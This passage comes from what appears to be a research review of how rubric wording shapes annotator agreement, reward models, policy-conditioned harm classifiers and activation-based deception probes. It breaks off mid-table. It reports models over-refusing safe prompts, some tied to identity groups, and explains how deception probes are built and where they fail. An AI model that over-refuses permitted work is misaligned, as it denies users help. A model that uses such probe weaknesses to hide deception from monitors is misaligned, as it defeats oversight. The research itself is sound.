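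The audit's categories are also open to dispute. The researchers labelled each conversation only once, and when they relabelled 400 of them, Cohen's kappa was 0.50. Judging from the published totals, about 120 of the 400 received a different label the second time. For example, one annotator called a lukewarm comment about the Black Lives Matter movement harmful, and another found it acceptable. The totals for each category barely changed, so the finding that few preferred replies were acceptable is more reliable than the label on any one conversation.

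Chehbouni and colleagues then trained three small language models on the data. They chose older models without extensive safety training so they could attribute any refusals to the dataset. Models trained only on the helpfulness half refused fewer than 2% of prompts, whether safe or unsafe. Adding the other half to the training data made the models refuse far more prompts of both kinds.

| Model trained on both halves | Unsafe prompts refused | Safe prompts refused |
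|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 61.2% | 33.7% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 44.2% | 16.0% |
| OPT 2.7B | 62.5% | 26.0% |

GPT-2 Large refused 92% of safe prompts that mentioned African Americans but only 20% of those with the word "older". Removing every training conversation whose prompt contained one of 50 identity terms reduced the share of safe prompts refused to 23.2% for GPT-2 Large and 21.4% for OPT, but raised it slightly for Pythia. At least two of the models therefore seem to have learned to associate certain groups with harm. A better definition of harm might not have prevented this, because the association could also come from which prompts the workers wrote.

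The researchers used direct preference optimisation, which applies the pairwise formula to the chatbot itself and needs no separate reward model, so these results are only indirect evidence about reward models. Before that step, they trained each model to imitate the preferred replies, which could explain why GPT-2 Large so often apologised or said that it didn't understand. They had no version of the data labelled under a stricter definition, so they couldn't isolate the effect of leaving harm undefined.

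### Rating one reply or choosing between two

Developers usually ask annotators to compare replies because they expect comparisons to be more reliable than ratings. *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025) tested this on 720 items from Anthropic's data, half from each task. The 33 annotators, recruited through a graduate computer science course, rated each reply from 1 to 5. At another time, they also compared the replies in pairs, recording which was better, if either, and by how much. Two people labelled each item.

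| Agreement between annotators | Single ratings | Paired preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Same choice of reply, or no preference | 54% | 59% |
| Weighted kappa for the choice | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| Weighted kappa for the scores | 0.48 | 0.43 |

Weighted kappa counts a large disagreement as worse than a small one. Neither ratings nor paired choices were clearly more reliable, but annotators' ratings matched their own paired choices only 60% of the time. Annotators also disagreed on mostly different items under each format. A reward model could therefore learn to rank items differently depending on the format, even though the agreement scores are similar.

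Dsouza and Kovatchev deliberately left "quality" undefined to encourage personal interpretations. Some people may have thought about safety when rating one reply and about usefulness when comparing two. A rubric that specified what to compare might make the two formats agree more closely, but the study didn't test one or train a reward model.

### Sparrow's separate rules

Google DeepMind's Sparrow, a chatbot from 2022, had 23 short written rules, such as "Do not offer financial advice." In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) trained one reward model on people's choices between replies and another on whether replies broke the rules. The rule model takes a dialogue and one rule as input and estimates the probability that Sparrow broke that rule, so it is an early policy-conditioned classifier.

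The researchers also tested whether specific rules make raters agree more. Raters judged the same dialogues against the specific harm rules and against one general rule, which banned statements "that could be considered harmful". The researchers merged the answers for the specific rules, counting a dialogue as harmful if it broke any of them. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.53 for the merged answers (95% interval 0.47 to 0.59) and 0.37 for the general rule (0.29 to 0.46).

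This is good evidence that the wording mattered, because the dialogues were the same. The comparison isn't fully controlled, though. No rater judged more than five rules per dialogue, so each merged label probably combined several people's answers, which may have made it more stable than one person's answer about general harm.

Glaese and colleagues compared two classifiers using 538 dialogues in which people had tried to make the chatbot break a specific rule. One classifier received the text of each rule, and the other learned only whether a dialogue had broken any rule.

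| Training data | AUC with the rule's text | AUC without it |
|---|---|---|
| Full training set | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| Half the training set | 0.81 | 0.69 |

The classifier given the rules did better with half the data than the general classifier did with all of it. Both learned from labels for the specific rules, not from answers to the vague question about general harm, so a difference in annotator agreement can't explain the difference in AUC. Their designs also differed, since the rule classifier predicted the word "Yes" or "No" after an instruction, while the general classifier used a new output layer that had to learn its task from scratch. The result supports giving a model the rule's text, but it doesn't show that higher agreement produces a better reward model.

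The general rule was still useful because it covered harms that the specific rules missed. When people tried to provoke any kind of harm, at least 19 of their dialogues contained such harms, all involving misinformation or dangerous information. A reward model trained only on the specific rules would have had no labels for these.

### Separate questions about helpfulness and harm

Annotators who give a single overall preference must decide how much harm outweighs how much help. If a user asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed answer is more helpful and a refusal is safer, so two annotators may choose differently because they weigh helpfulness and safety differently. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) had annotators judge the two separately. They first checked each reply against 14 categories of harm and marked it safe only if it posed no risk in any of them. They then ranked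 pairs of replies once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness.

To test the effect of asking about helpfulness and harmlessness separately, the researchers had annotators give only one overall preference for replies from the same round. Agreement was 61.65%, compared with 69.00% for helpfulness and 66.53% for harmlessness when the questions were separate. The researchers also checked a tenth of the labels, and approved at least 90% of those from the separate questions but fewer than 80% of those from the single question.

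Annotators agreed less with each other and with the researchers when they answered a single question than when they answered separate ones. The replies were the same in both cases, so the form of the question is the most likely reason. The annotators' preparation may also have contributed, because they found the separate questions confusing at first and the researchers wrote guides with examples to explain them.

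Dai and colleagues trained a reward model on the helpfulness rankings and a "cost model" on the harm labels. The cost model also learned to score unsafe replies above zero and safe ones below zero. Its scores could therefore identify pairs in which both replies were harmful, which labels that record only the better reply can't do.

| What the model predicted | Accuracy over three rounds |
|---|---|
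| Which reply is more helpful | 75.7% to 78.1% |
| Which reply is more harmful | 74.2% to 76.1% |
| Whether a reply is safe | 84.5% to 95.6% |

The researchers give no comparable accuracy figure for a reward model trained on overall preferences. They compared the finished chatbots and found that training on the single preference made a chatbot much more helpful but improved its safety far less than the full method did. That comparison changed the training as well as the rubric. The full method maximised helpfulness while keeping the average harm score below a limit, and it automatically gave harm more weight whenever the chatbot exceeded that limit. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024) reports a similar advantage for separate preferences, but it also changed both the training and the rubric.

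A good cost model doesn't guarantee a safe chatbot. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that the method doesn't formally guarantee that the trained chatbot will stay within the cost limit. Because the limit applies to the average cost, very safe replies to most prompts can offset harmful replies to a few.

### OpenAI's rule-based rewards

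*Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes how an underspecified rubric misled annotators at OpenAI. When ranking replies to users who mentioned self-harm, some annotators preferred those with the phone number of a US suicide hotline, which would not help users in other countries. A reward model could easily learn this preference, because the number is easy to recognise and the annotators' mistake was systematic.

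Their alternative keeps the rubric's individual criteria in the reward:

1. Researchers turn the policy into yes-or-no statements about a reply, such as "contains a short apology" or "criticises the user".
2. For each kind of request, rules specify which combinations of answers are ideal, less good or unacceptable. A refusal with a short apology is ideal for a criminal request but unacceptable for a harmless one.
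3. An LLM judge estimates the probability that each statement is true of a reply.
4. A simple program learns a weight for each probability, so that ideal replies score above less good ones, and less good ones above unacceptable ones.

The chatbot then trains on

total reward = helpfulness score + sum of (weight × probability)

The researchers checked the judge against their own labels for 518 replies. The largest model judged the statements correctly 93.6% of the time, and the smallest 43.8%. The researchers had adjusted the judge's instructions by hand using the same 518 replies, so its accuracy on new replies may be lower.

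The experiment compared three chatbots. One was trained only for helpfulness, another was also trained on safety ratings from people, and the third was trained with the rule-based rewards. Researchers who knew the policy well judged the replies without knowing which chatbot had written them.

| Training | Replies without unsafe content | Safe prompts not refused | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
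| Human safety ratings | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| Rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

F1 here combines the first two columns with equal weight. The rule-based rewards had the highest F1, but a company that considered one unsafe reply worse than several needless refusals might still choose the human ratings.

The experiment changed who applied the policy, which replies they judged and how the judgements entered training. The annotators also had detailed guidelines and had labelled similar prompts for months, so the result does not show that a detailed rubric works better than a vague one.

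The choice of replies was particularly important, because even a sound clause about needless refusals can't influence a reward model if hardly any pair of replies illustrates it. In the first training run on human ratings, the chatbot refused every test prompt that it should have answered. Mu and colleagues traced this to the data, which had too few low-rated refusals of harmless requests to teach the reward model that such refusals were bad. They fixed the data before making the comparison. For the rule-based method, they had a model write good and bad replies to every prompt, so the program that set the weights always had both.

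### Later rubrics for refusals

Some newer rubrics try to stop reward models from favouring empty refusals. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which extends the separate-question method to models that handle images, tells annotators to score a simple refusal 0 for harmlessness unless it offers a useful next step or tries to reduce the harm. Only replies with a thorough explanation can earn a 2 or 3. This corrects the incentive in Anthropic's early data, but it brings helpfulness back into the question about harm. A brief refusal to explain how to build a bomb prevents harm, but a reward model trained on these scores may learn to score a long lecture higher.

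*Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) uses a written rubric directly during training. For harmless prompts, the reward is the average of a score from a trained reward model that encourages helpful answers and a score from GPT-5-mini, which applies a written definition of refusal. The definition covers direct refusals with typical phrases, so GPT-5-mini could miss a reply that doesn't answer but avoids those phrases. The paper also sets out a five-level scale that distinguishes a partial answer from a flat refusal and from a reply that scolds the user or ends the conversation.

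A judge that always passes the same kind of evasive reply has the same effect as the faulty clause. Averaging its score with another reward only weakens the chatbot's incentive to produce more of those replies.

### Which comparisons isolate the rubric

The comparisons that change little except the annotators' question measure agreement, while those that measure a trained model change other things as well.

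| Comparison | Measured result | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Dsouza and Kovatchev, ratings or pairs | Kappa 0.38 and 0.40 for the choice | Only the labelling format |
| Glaese and colleagues, specific rules or general harm | Alpha 0.53 and 0.37 | The question, and probably how many people contributed to each label |
| Glaese and colleagues, classifier with or without rules | AUC 0.85 and 0.77 | The model's input and design, but not the labels |
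| Dai and colleagues, separate or single question | Agreement 69.00% and 66.53%, against 61.65% | The question, and possibly the preparation |
| Dai and colleagues, finished chatbots | Larger safety gain with separate questions | The question and the training method |
| Mu and colleagues, rule-based rewards or human ratings | F1 97.1 and 91.7 for the chatbot | The labeller, the replies and the training method |

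A direct test of how rubrics affect reward models would have annotators label the same pairs under two rubrics, and would then train an otherwise identical reward model on each set of labels. People who know the intended policy would have to label the test pairs independently.

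## How harm classifiers carry over from one rubric to another

A company may revise its harm rubric after training a classifier, or adopt a classifier that someone else trained under a different rubric. A traditional classifier learns its standard from labelled examples and keeps applying it until someone retrains it. A policy-conditioned classifier takes the written policy as input, so a company can in principle change the standard by editing the policy.

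### The same definitions in five layouts

In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) kept the definitions fixed and changed only how the screen presented the questions. They recruited 917 people in the United States to label 3,000 tweets as hate speech, offensive language, both or neither. Everyone read the same tutorial and could reopen the definitions at any time. They randomly assigned each person to one of five layouts and collected three labels per tweet under each layout.

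They then trained a separate BERT model, a language model from 2018, on the labels from each layout and tested every model on labels from all five. The last column of the table gives each model's balanced accuracy on hate speech, which is the average of its accuracy on items labelled "hate speech" and its accuracy on items labelled "not hate speech". Guessing scores 0.5.

| Layout | Labelled hate speech | Labelled offensive | Balanced accuracy, hate speech |
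|---|---|---|---|
| Both labels on one screen | 26.8% | 51.6% | 0.690 |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 29.6% | 58.8% | 0.704 |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 28.2% | 58.5% | 0.681 |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all again for offensive language | 33.5% | 54.4% | 0.701 |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all again for hate speech | 31.8% | 59.0% | 0.696 |

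One layout produced a quarter more hate speech labels than another, although the definitions were identical. The layout that showed both options on a single screen produced the fewest labels for both hate speech and offensive language. Kern and colleagues suggest that people may have ticked one box and moved on, or concentrated too much on the difference between the two labels. The tutorial may have encouraged this by defining offensive language as language that "does not meet the requirements of hate speech", although it also showed a tweet that counted as both. Seeing the two options side by side may have made people more likely to treat them as alternatives.

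The order of the questions also seems to matter. Annotators applied the hate speech label slightly more often when the hate speech question came first, and an earlier experiment by some of the same researchers found a larger difference (46.6% when it came first and 39.3% when it came second). Tiredness could have affected the labels in layouts where annotators went through their tweets twice, but the study didn't test any of these explanations.

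Kern and colleagues found that models had no advantage on test labels from the layout they were trained on, as would be expected if each layout had taught its model a different idea of hate speech. The layout used to collect the test labels had a clearer effect. With test labels from the single screen, models got their highest scores on hate speech but scored below average on offensive language. The layouts therefore seem to have changed how predictable the labels were more than what the models learned.

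The models' predictions support this. On hate speech, predictions from models trained on different layouts agreed with an alpha of 0.75 to 0.84, while the majority labels from different layouts agreed at only 0.48 to 0.60. Training probably averaged out many of the individual annotators' quirks. No two groups used the same layout, so the study can't separate the disagreement between majority labels that came from the layout from the disagreement that would have appeared between any two sets of three annotators.

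The experiment covers English tweets and small models from several years ago. Kern and colleagues didn't know whether language models used as annotators would also be sensitive to layout. Sachdeva and Boudol's later test on hate speech suggests that question order mainly affects weaker models. For human labels, Kern and colleagues recommend mixing several layouts, particularly in test sets, so that a score doesn't depend on a single layout.

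### Relabelling difficult prompts

Relabelling can also change the way of judging while keeping much the same categories. Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026), in *Paved with True Intents*, relabelled part of WildGuardMix, a large collection of chatbot prompts marked harmful or safe. To find hard cases, they trained three small classifiers on a tenth of the data, then kept prompts from the rest if the classifiers' average probability of harm was between 0.35 and 0.65.

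Six university students then divided up the prompts and relabelled them without seeing the original labels. They used WildGuardMix's harm categories, but first had to write one sentence describing what the user wanted. One prompt, for example, addressed the chatbot as a sharpshooter in a dystopian future and then asked for help with aiming in a video game. The annotator wrote that the user wanted tips for the game and marked the prompt completely safe.

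The final set had 1,275 prompts, and 27.5% of them changed label. About 15.2% went from safe to harmful and 12.3% from harmful to safe, so the share of harmful prompts rose by only about 3 percentage points. Changes from safe to harmful were more common among prompts written to disguise their purpose (18.7%) than among the others (7.0%).

These changes were not all corrections. On the 225 prompts that more than one student labelled, the students' kappa was 0.55. If the two labels were about equally common, pairs of students disagreed between a fifth and a quarter of the time, which is not much less than the share of labels that changed. Many of the prompts could reasonably have received either label. The figure of 27.5% applies only to prompts on which the small classifiers were uncertain, and it would probably be much lower for the whole collection.

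To find out whether the new labels were better for training, Ferrao and colleagues trained the same model on the same prompts with each set of labels. They measured mean F1, the equally weighted average of the F1 scores for harmful prompts on five test sets. For example, their model trained on both the new labels and the written intentions scored 0.876, 0.936, 0.805, 0.702 and 0.792, for a mean of 0.822.

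Mean F1 was 0.800 with the original labels and 0.811 with the new ones. Four of the five test sets came from other projects with their own definitions of harm, so the new labels may have carried over slightly better. But the gain is small and could be partly luck, since a similar score in the same paper has a 95% interval of about ±0.012. Adding the written intentions raised the mean by the same amount again.

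Two classifiers rank in opposite orders on the same test sets. WildGuard, which was trained on WildGuardMix, scored 0.888 on that project's own test set and 0.724 on OpenAI's moderation set. Google's ShieldGemma scored 0.512 on the first and 0.814 on the second. The sets differ in their prompts as well as their rubrics, so these scores can't show whether a classifier did worse on one set because the rubric was unfamiliar or because the prompts were.

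### How wrong test labels distort a score

Suppose a classifier gives the correct label for 95% of items, but 10% of the test labels are wrong. If the two kinds of error are independent, the classifier and the test label are both right on 0.95 × 0.90 = 85.5% of items and both wrong on 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.5%. With only two possible labels, two wrong answers match, so the measured accuracy is 85.5% + 0.5% = 86%.

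In general,

reported accuracy = accuracy × (1 − label error) + (1 − accuracy) × label error

A perfect classifier would score 90% on this test, and one with a true accuracy of 90% would score 82%. The label errors lower every good score. They also shrink a 5-point difference in true accuracy between two classifiers to 4 points on the test, which makes small improvements harder to detect.

Errors are often not independent, though. A classifier and its test labels may be wrong in the same way because both are based on the same faulty rubric clause, or they may both be wrong on the same confusing items.

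| Where the 95% accurate classifier makes its mistakes | Reported accuracy |
|---|---|
| Only on items with correct test labels | 85% |
| Independently of the errors in the test labels | 86% |
| Only on items with wrong test labels | 95% |

If 10% of the test labels were wrong, a classifier that had learned every error would score 100%, although its true accuracy would be 90%. It would outscore a more accurate classifier until someone corrected the labels.

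Label errors lower F1 much more when harm is rare. If 100 of 1,000 items are harmful, and 10% of the labels are wrong among both the harmful and the harmless items, the test set has 180 items labelled harmful, 90 of them correctly. A perfect classifier flags the 100 harmful items, but only 90 of these are labelled harmful. Its precision is 0.90, its recall is 90 / 180 = 0.50, and its F1 is 0.64. A low F1 on ordinary traffic can therefore come from errors in the test labels alone.

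### How gpt-oss-safeguard learned to apply a policy

OpenAI made the two gpt-oss-safeguard models, with about 20 billion and 120 billion parameters, by further training its openly available gpt-oss models. The safeguard models generate written reasoning before a verdict.

The method comes from an internal tool called Safety Reasoner, which OpenAI trained by rewarding it for matching experts' verdicts. OpenAI says this taught the tool to reason from the policy to the verdict. Such training can work as intended only if the policies vary, because a model that saw the same policy in every example could earn the reward by memorising that policy's boundary and ignoring its text.

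OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) describes a test in which each model received several policies at once. An answer counted as correct only if the model gave the right label under every policy. The table gives the results, along with F1 scores on two public test sets: OpenAI's moderation set from 2022 and ToxicChat, which consists of real messages to a chatbot.

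| Model | Right under every policy | OpenAI moderation set, F1 | ToxicChat, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Reasoner (internal) | 52.2% | 82.8 | 81.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9 | 79.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9 | 79.9 |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% | 79.8 | 81.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% | 80.4 | 76.7 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1% | 78.7 | 75.9 |

The 46.3% score is consistent with much higher accuracy on each policy, because the marking requires the classifier to be right on all of them at once. If there were five policies and mistakes on them were independent, 46.3% would correspond to about 86% accuracy on each. OpenAI doesn't give the number of policies or the scores on individual policies.

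The most useful comparison is between each gpt-oss-safeguard model and the gpt-oss model it came from, because only the additional training differs. That training raised the multi-policy score by 11.5 points for the smaller model and 13.8 for the larger, and raised scores on the public sets by between 2.5 and 4.2 points. The gain may be larger on the multi-policy test because that test is harder, or because its policies and labels come from the same company as the training. OpenAI doesn't say whether the models had trained on any of the test policies, so the results are weaker evidence about policies written by other people.

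The wording of the policy may also greatly affect a model's score. OpenAI gave the models a short prompt for ToxicChat, adapted from some of its internal policies, and the larger one reached an F1 of 79.3. Ferrao and colleagues tested the same model on ToxicChat with the prompt format recommended on its download page, and it scored 64.3. Other details of the two tests could account for some of the gap. Still, a published score for a policy-conditioned classifier depends on both the model and the policy used in the test, so a company that writes its own policy has to test the model again.

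### Writing a policy for a model to read

The *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard*, by OpenAI and ROOST, a non-profit that develops open safety tools, recommends a policy with four parts. The table applies this structure to the earlier example about an aunt's will.

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Instruction | Return 1 if the reply breaks this policy and 0 if it does not. |
| Definitions | "Pressure" means a threat, a withdrawal of help, or any use of the relative's dependence on the user. |
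| Criteria | 1: the reply helps the user to deceive, pressure or isolate a relative over property. 0: the reply helps the user to make an honest request. |
| Examples | "Cancel your Sunday visits until she agrees" is 1. "Tell her plainly why you would like the house" is 0. |

The guide suggests four to six short examples close to the boundary, some on each side. This fits the evidence that borderline examples help human annotators more than obvious ones. One of OpenAI's sample policies, on dangerous activities for teenagers, allows a question about why a viral medicine challenge is dangerous and prohibits a message urging someone to try it. Both have the same subject, so the model can't tell them apart by topic.

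ROOST and OpenAI also advise against words such as "generally" and "usually", which suggest exceptions without naming them. A policy should require human review for any type of case it can't settle. If two rules can conflict, the policy should specify which takes priority. For example, if a reply quotes a threatening message to help the user report it, it must be clear whether the ban on threats or the exemption for reporting applies.

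According to the guide, early testing suggested that policies work best at about 400 to 600 tokens (very roughly 300 to 450 English words), although the models can give reasonable results with policies of around 10,000 tokens. The guide gives no figures for this and recommends experimenting. But very short definitions led models to flag far too many posts in the Bluesky study by Majumdar and colleagues.

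Putting several policies in one prompt slightly but meaningfully reduces accuracy, according to the guide. A company with ten harm policies therefore has to choose between ten separate checks, which cost more, and one combined check that makes more mistakes.

### Where labelled examples still do better

OpenAI found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labels can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, which reads the policy directly. OpenAI gives no scores for this comparison, but recommends considering such classifiers for more complex risks. One likely reason for their advantage is that a large set of labels contains thousands of small decisions that a 500-word policy leaves open. For example, a classifier can learn how experts treat sarcasm or song lyrics even if nobody wrote the convention down.

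Trained classifiers are also faster and use less computing power than safety reasoning, which has taken up as much as 16% of all the computing power in some of OpenAI's product launches. For subjects such as biology and self-harm, the company first runs small classifiers that catch nearly everything relevant, then has Safety Reasoner apply the detailed policy to what they flag. This reduces the computing power needed, but a revised policy can only affect content that the small classifiers pass on. If the revision covers a kind of harm they were not trained to detect, the company still has to retrain them.

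The case for a policy-conditioned classifier is strongest when a harm is new, when the rules change often, or when a company has too few examples to train on. A company could also start with a policy-conditioned classifier and train a dedicated one once it has collected enough reliable labels.

### Training on one policy and testing on others

A model can fail to apply the policy it is given. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* tests for this with 62 pairs of images, each made up of an unsafe image and a copy edited to remove the harmful detail, for instance by turning a weapon into a camera. People labelled all the images under five policies. The most permissive, L1, treats every image as safe. L3 and L4 are close to ordinary social norms, and L5 is so strict that it bans a picture of a couple kissing.

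The researchers trained a general vision model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, under one policy at a time and tested it under all five. They trained it either by fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce a given answer, or by reinforcement learning, in which it writes its own reasoning and earns a reward if the verdict is right. The scores are F1, except for L1, where they are accuracy because no image is unsafe.

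| Training | L1 | L2 | L3 | L4 | L5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.5 | 20.6 | 37.4 | 70.9 | 70.3 |
| Fine-tuning on L1 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reinforcement learning on L1 | 50.0 | 20.6 | 35.0 | 71.0 | 65.7 |
| Fine-tuning on L4 | 62.7 | 14.6 | 41.0 | 73.7 | 58.4 |
| Reinforcement learning on L4 | 43.2 | 19.2 | 38.6 | 75.2 | 73.6 |
| Fine-tuning on L5 | 40.7 | 19.2 | 41.0 | 73.0 | 84.4 |
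| Reinforcement learning on L5 | 42.4 | 18.4 | 37.8 | 71.6 | 72.9 |

The second row shows the most striking result, but it is less informative than some others because every correct answer under L1 is "safe". The model learned to say "safe" every time, and F1 is 0 for any model that flags nothing. Fine-tuning on L4, a more realistic case, raised the L4 score by about 3 points and lowered the L5 score by 12, as if the model were partly applying the policy it had learned instead of the one it was given.

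Fine-tuning on L5 lowered scores less. They fell by only about 7 points under L1 and 1 point under L2, and rose slightly under L3 and L4, although the paper describes the L1 and L2 losses as severe. With so few images, differences of a few points mean little.

Reinforcement learning caused smaller losses than fine-tuning, but usually smaller gains too. Training on L5 with reinforcement learning improved the L5 score by less than 3 points, compared with 14 for fine-tuning. Part of reinforcement learning's apparent advantage may come from changing the model less.

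QwenGuard-7B, an earlier classifier trained on a single set of rules, scored 84.6 on the test set that matches its training data but averaged 32.8 across the five policies, well below the 48.7 of the general model with no safety training. It had also become worse at following instructions in general. When asked how many cars were approaching in a photograph and told to answer with a single letter, it produced a long safety assessment.

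The researchers' own method, reinforcement learning on edited image pairs, averaged 49.4 across the five policies, much better than QwenGuard but less than a point above the general model. Their training avoided most of the damage that fine-tuning on a fixed policy can do, but it did not clearly make the model better at following new policies.

### Training on many policies

If training on one policy teaches a model to ignore the text, training on many might teach it to read. Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *GSPR*, used 167 policies from 19 different lists of harms, including rules from technology companies' human resources departments. Each training prompt contained a different selection of policies, and the model had to give a verdict and name the policy that the text broke. Its reward was

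reward = format score × (a × correct verdict + b × correct category)

where a and b add up to 1, and the format score is 1, 0.5 or 0.

A model can often guess "unsafe" from a general sense of harm. On four test sets, GPT-5 gave the right safety verdict for 84.8% of items but the right category for only 75.4%. Rewarding the correct category encourages the model to compare the text with the rules. But when an item was unsafe, the policies selected for the prompt always included the one it broke, so the model was never trained on content that most rubrics prohibit and the active one allows. Li and colleagues report that GSPR generalised to new lists of harms better than other classifiers, which is a different ability from recognising content that the active rubric permits.

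In *SingGuard*, Bai, He and colleagues (2026) trained a text-and-image model at the Chinese company Ant Group to handle both kinds of change. They kept each item the same and edited the rules by widening a ban, adding an exemption, or changing what evidence a rule requires, then relabelled the item to match. For example, instructions for cleaning a gun could be unsafe under a rule against any advice on weapons, but safe once the rule exempts maintenance. Language models wrote and checked most of these rules and labels.

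The test has 2,000 items in four equal groups. The first label in each row is the one the item would normally receive, and the second is the correct label under the supplied rules. A classifier that always gave the normal label, regardless of the rules, would score 50%.

| Normal label → label under the supplied rules | Qwen3-VL-8B | SingGuard, with full reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe → unsafe | 52.4% | 75.8% |
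| Safe → safe | 94.4% | 91.6% |
| Unsafe → safe | 73.8% | 72.2% |
| Safe → unsafe | 38.0% | 57.0% |
| Average | 64.65% | 74.15% |

SingGuard improved on the general model only where the right answer was "unsafe". It caught about 20 percentage points more of the violations and wrongly flagged only 2 or 3 points more of the permitted items, so it wasn't simply flagging more of everything. It was better at enforcing new bans but no better at accepting content after the ban on it had been removed, and it still labelled more than a quarter of those items unsafe.

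Full reasoning took 7.28 seconds per item, while a direct answer took 0.43 seconds and scored 71.95%. Qwen3-32B-Thinking, a larger general model, reached 70.85% without the special training, so greater ability alone can provide much of the gain. The test rules also came from much the same process as the training rules, and a real policy team might write quite different ones. *SingGuard* warns that vague or conflicting rules can still cause inconsistent verdicts.

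An experiment with policies from different sources gives a less encouraging result. In *UNIGUARD*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) started with Qwen3Guard-Gen-0.6B, a small safety classifier for prompts and replies. They rewrote 1,000 safety cases in several formats, such as a long conversation or the log of an AI agent using software tools, and trained the classifier to treat versions of the same case alike. This data contained no special policies. They then made a second version by adding examples based on the training portion of PolicyGuardBench, a benchmark that asks whether an agent's log breaks a given policy.

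The table shows F1 on PolicyGuardBench, DynaBench and ATBench. DynaBench supplies a different policy with each conversation, and ATBench tests for unsafe behaviour in agents' logs.

| Model | PolicyGuardBench | DynaBench | ATBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-0.6B, the starting point | 4.26 | 56.67 | 9.83 |
| UniGuard-0.6B, trained on formats | 64.78 | 74.93 | 66.40 |
| UniGuard-0.6B, trained on formats and policies | 70.26 | 75.32 | 66.54 |
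| PolicyGuard-4B | 87.59 | 72.00 | 7.05 |
| DynaGuard-4B | 59.25 | 75.50 | 60.47 |
| GPT-5.2 | 81.79 | 76.90 | 66.52 |

Adding policies raised the PolicyGuardBench score by 5.5 points, but the other two scores by less than half a point. Pham and colleagues note that the added policies came from the same area as those in the test. The model seems to have learned that kind of policy, or how the benchmark presents it, rather than how to apply policies in general. Two larger classifiers built for policy checking show a similar pattern. PolicyGuard-4B has the highest score on PolicyGuardBench and the lowest on ATBench, while DynaGuard-4B does well on DynaBench and poorly on PolicyGuardBench.

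Most of UniGuard's improvement came from training on formats. The original classifier missed nearly every violation in the agents' logs, and training on similar material helped much more than training on policies. Poor results under a new rubric may therefore be due to an unfamiliar kind of text rather than the rubric itself. UniGuard's scores are also less impressive than they seem. If half the items in a test are violations, a classifier that flags everything has an F1 of 66.7, which is close to UniGuard's results on two of the three benchmarks.

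A company changing its rubric can separate these problems with a fairly small test. It can take items in a format the classifier already handles well, have people label them under the old and new wording, and score the classifier on the items whose labels changed. Added and dropped bans need separate scores, since SingGuard improved on only one of the two.

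## How honesty classifiers carry over from one definition to another

An honesty classifier can use a model's text or its activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes each word. Researchers call a small classifier trained on activations a probe. Probes take little compute to run and might catch a lie that the text alone doesn't reveal. A probe's training examples imply a definition of dishonesty, even though the probe never receives a written rubric, and this definition may differ from the one used to label the test.

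### How an instruction pair defines deception

Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, describe the standard way to train a deception probe:

1. Instructions. The researchers write a pair of instructions, one honest and one dishonest. The usual pair tells the model to pretend to be an honest or a dishonest person making statements about the world.
2. Forced answer. They insert the same short statement, such as a fact about blue whales, as the model's answer to both instructions. The model doesn't choose the words.
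3. Activations. They record the activations at one layer of the model and average them over the answer, except for its last five tokens (words or parts of words). Leaving these out stops the probe from learning whether the statement turns out to be true.
4. Fitting. A program finds a weight for each activation so that the score is high after the dishonest instruction and low after the honest one.

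The score is a weighted sum:

score = sum of (weight × activation) + constant

Because the answers are identical, the two groups differ only in the instruction. "Deceptive" therefore means "written after this instruction", and the instruction's wording defines the label as a rubric would for annotators, although no annotator reads it.

One pair of instructions might contrast stating a fact with stating its opposite, and another might contrast openness with leaving out context. These resemble two of the definitions in the letting example, a false statement and a misleading omission. But the training data for the omission probe contains no actual omissions, because the answer is the same blue whale fact under both instructions. The probe learns only how the activations change when the model is instructed to omit things.

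### What 2,000 probes showed

Natarajan and colleagues wrote 57 instruction pairs with the help of a language model. Sixteen targeted specific types of deception, such as white lies, evasion and forged evidence. Others varied the phrasing of a general honest or dishonest instruction, and seven were controls, such as joking. They also prepared 12 sets of training facts, ranging from simple comparisons to chains of inference.

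They then trained 2,000 probes with different combinations of instructions, facts, layers and parts of the answer. They scored every probe on the same 150 answers and calculated how much of the variation in AUC each choice explained.

| Choice | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction pair | 70.6% | 71.0% |
| Layer | 2.7% | 5.8% |
| Training facts | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| Part of the answer | 0.6% | 0.3% |

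As *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) notes, these figures compare probes fitted under different contrasts and scored on a fixed set, so they don't measure how one finished probe behaves when a user changes the prompt. They also depend on how much the instructions and facts varied. The instructions differed greatly in meaning, while the facts were all short statements, and more varied texts might have explained more than 2.5%.

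In *Rift* (2026), a probe trained on lies about one subject reached an AUC of 1.0 on other subjects. But every lie came from the same role-play prompt, and every honest answer followed a short, direct question. The probe may have learned to recognise the role-play prompt, and the test could not show whether it had. Testing on a wider range of topics is therefore not enough to establish that a probe detects lying.

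Natarajan and colleagues next tested probes for Gemma 2 9B on answers from ten deception datasets, which the model had written itself.

| Probe | Mean AUC |
|---|---|
| Generic honest and dishonest pair | 0.689 |
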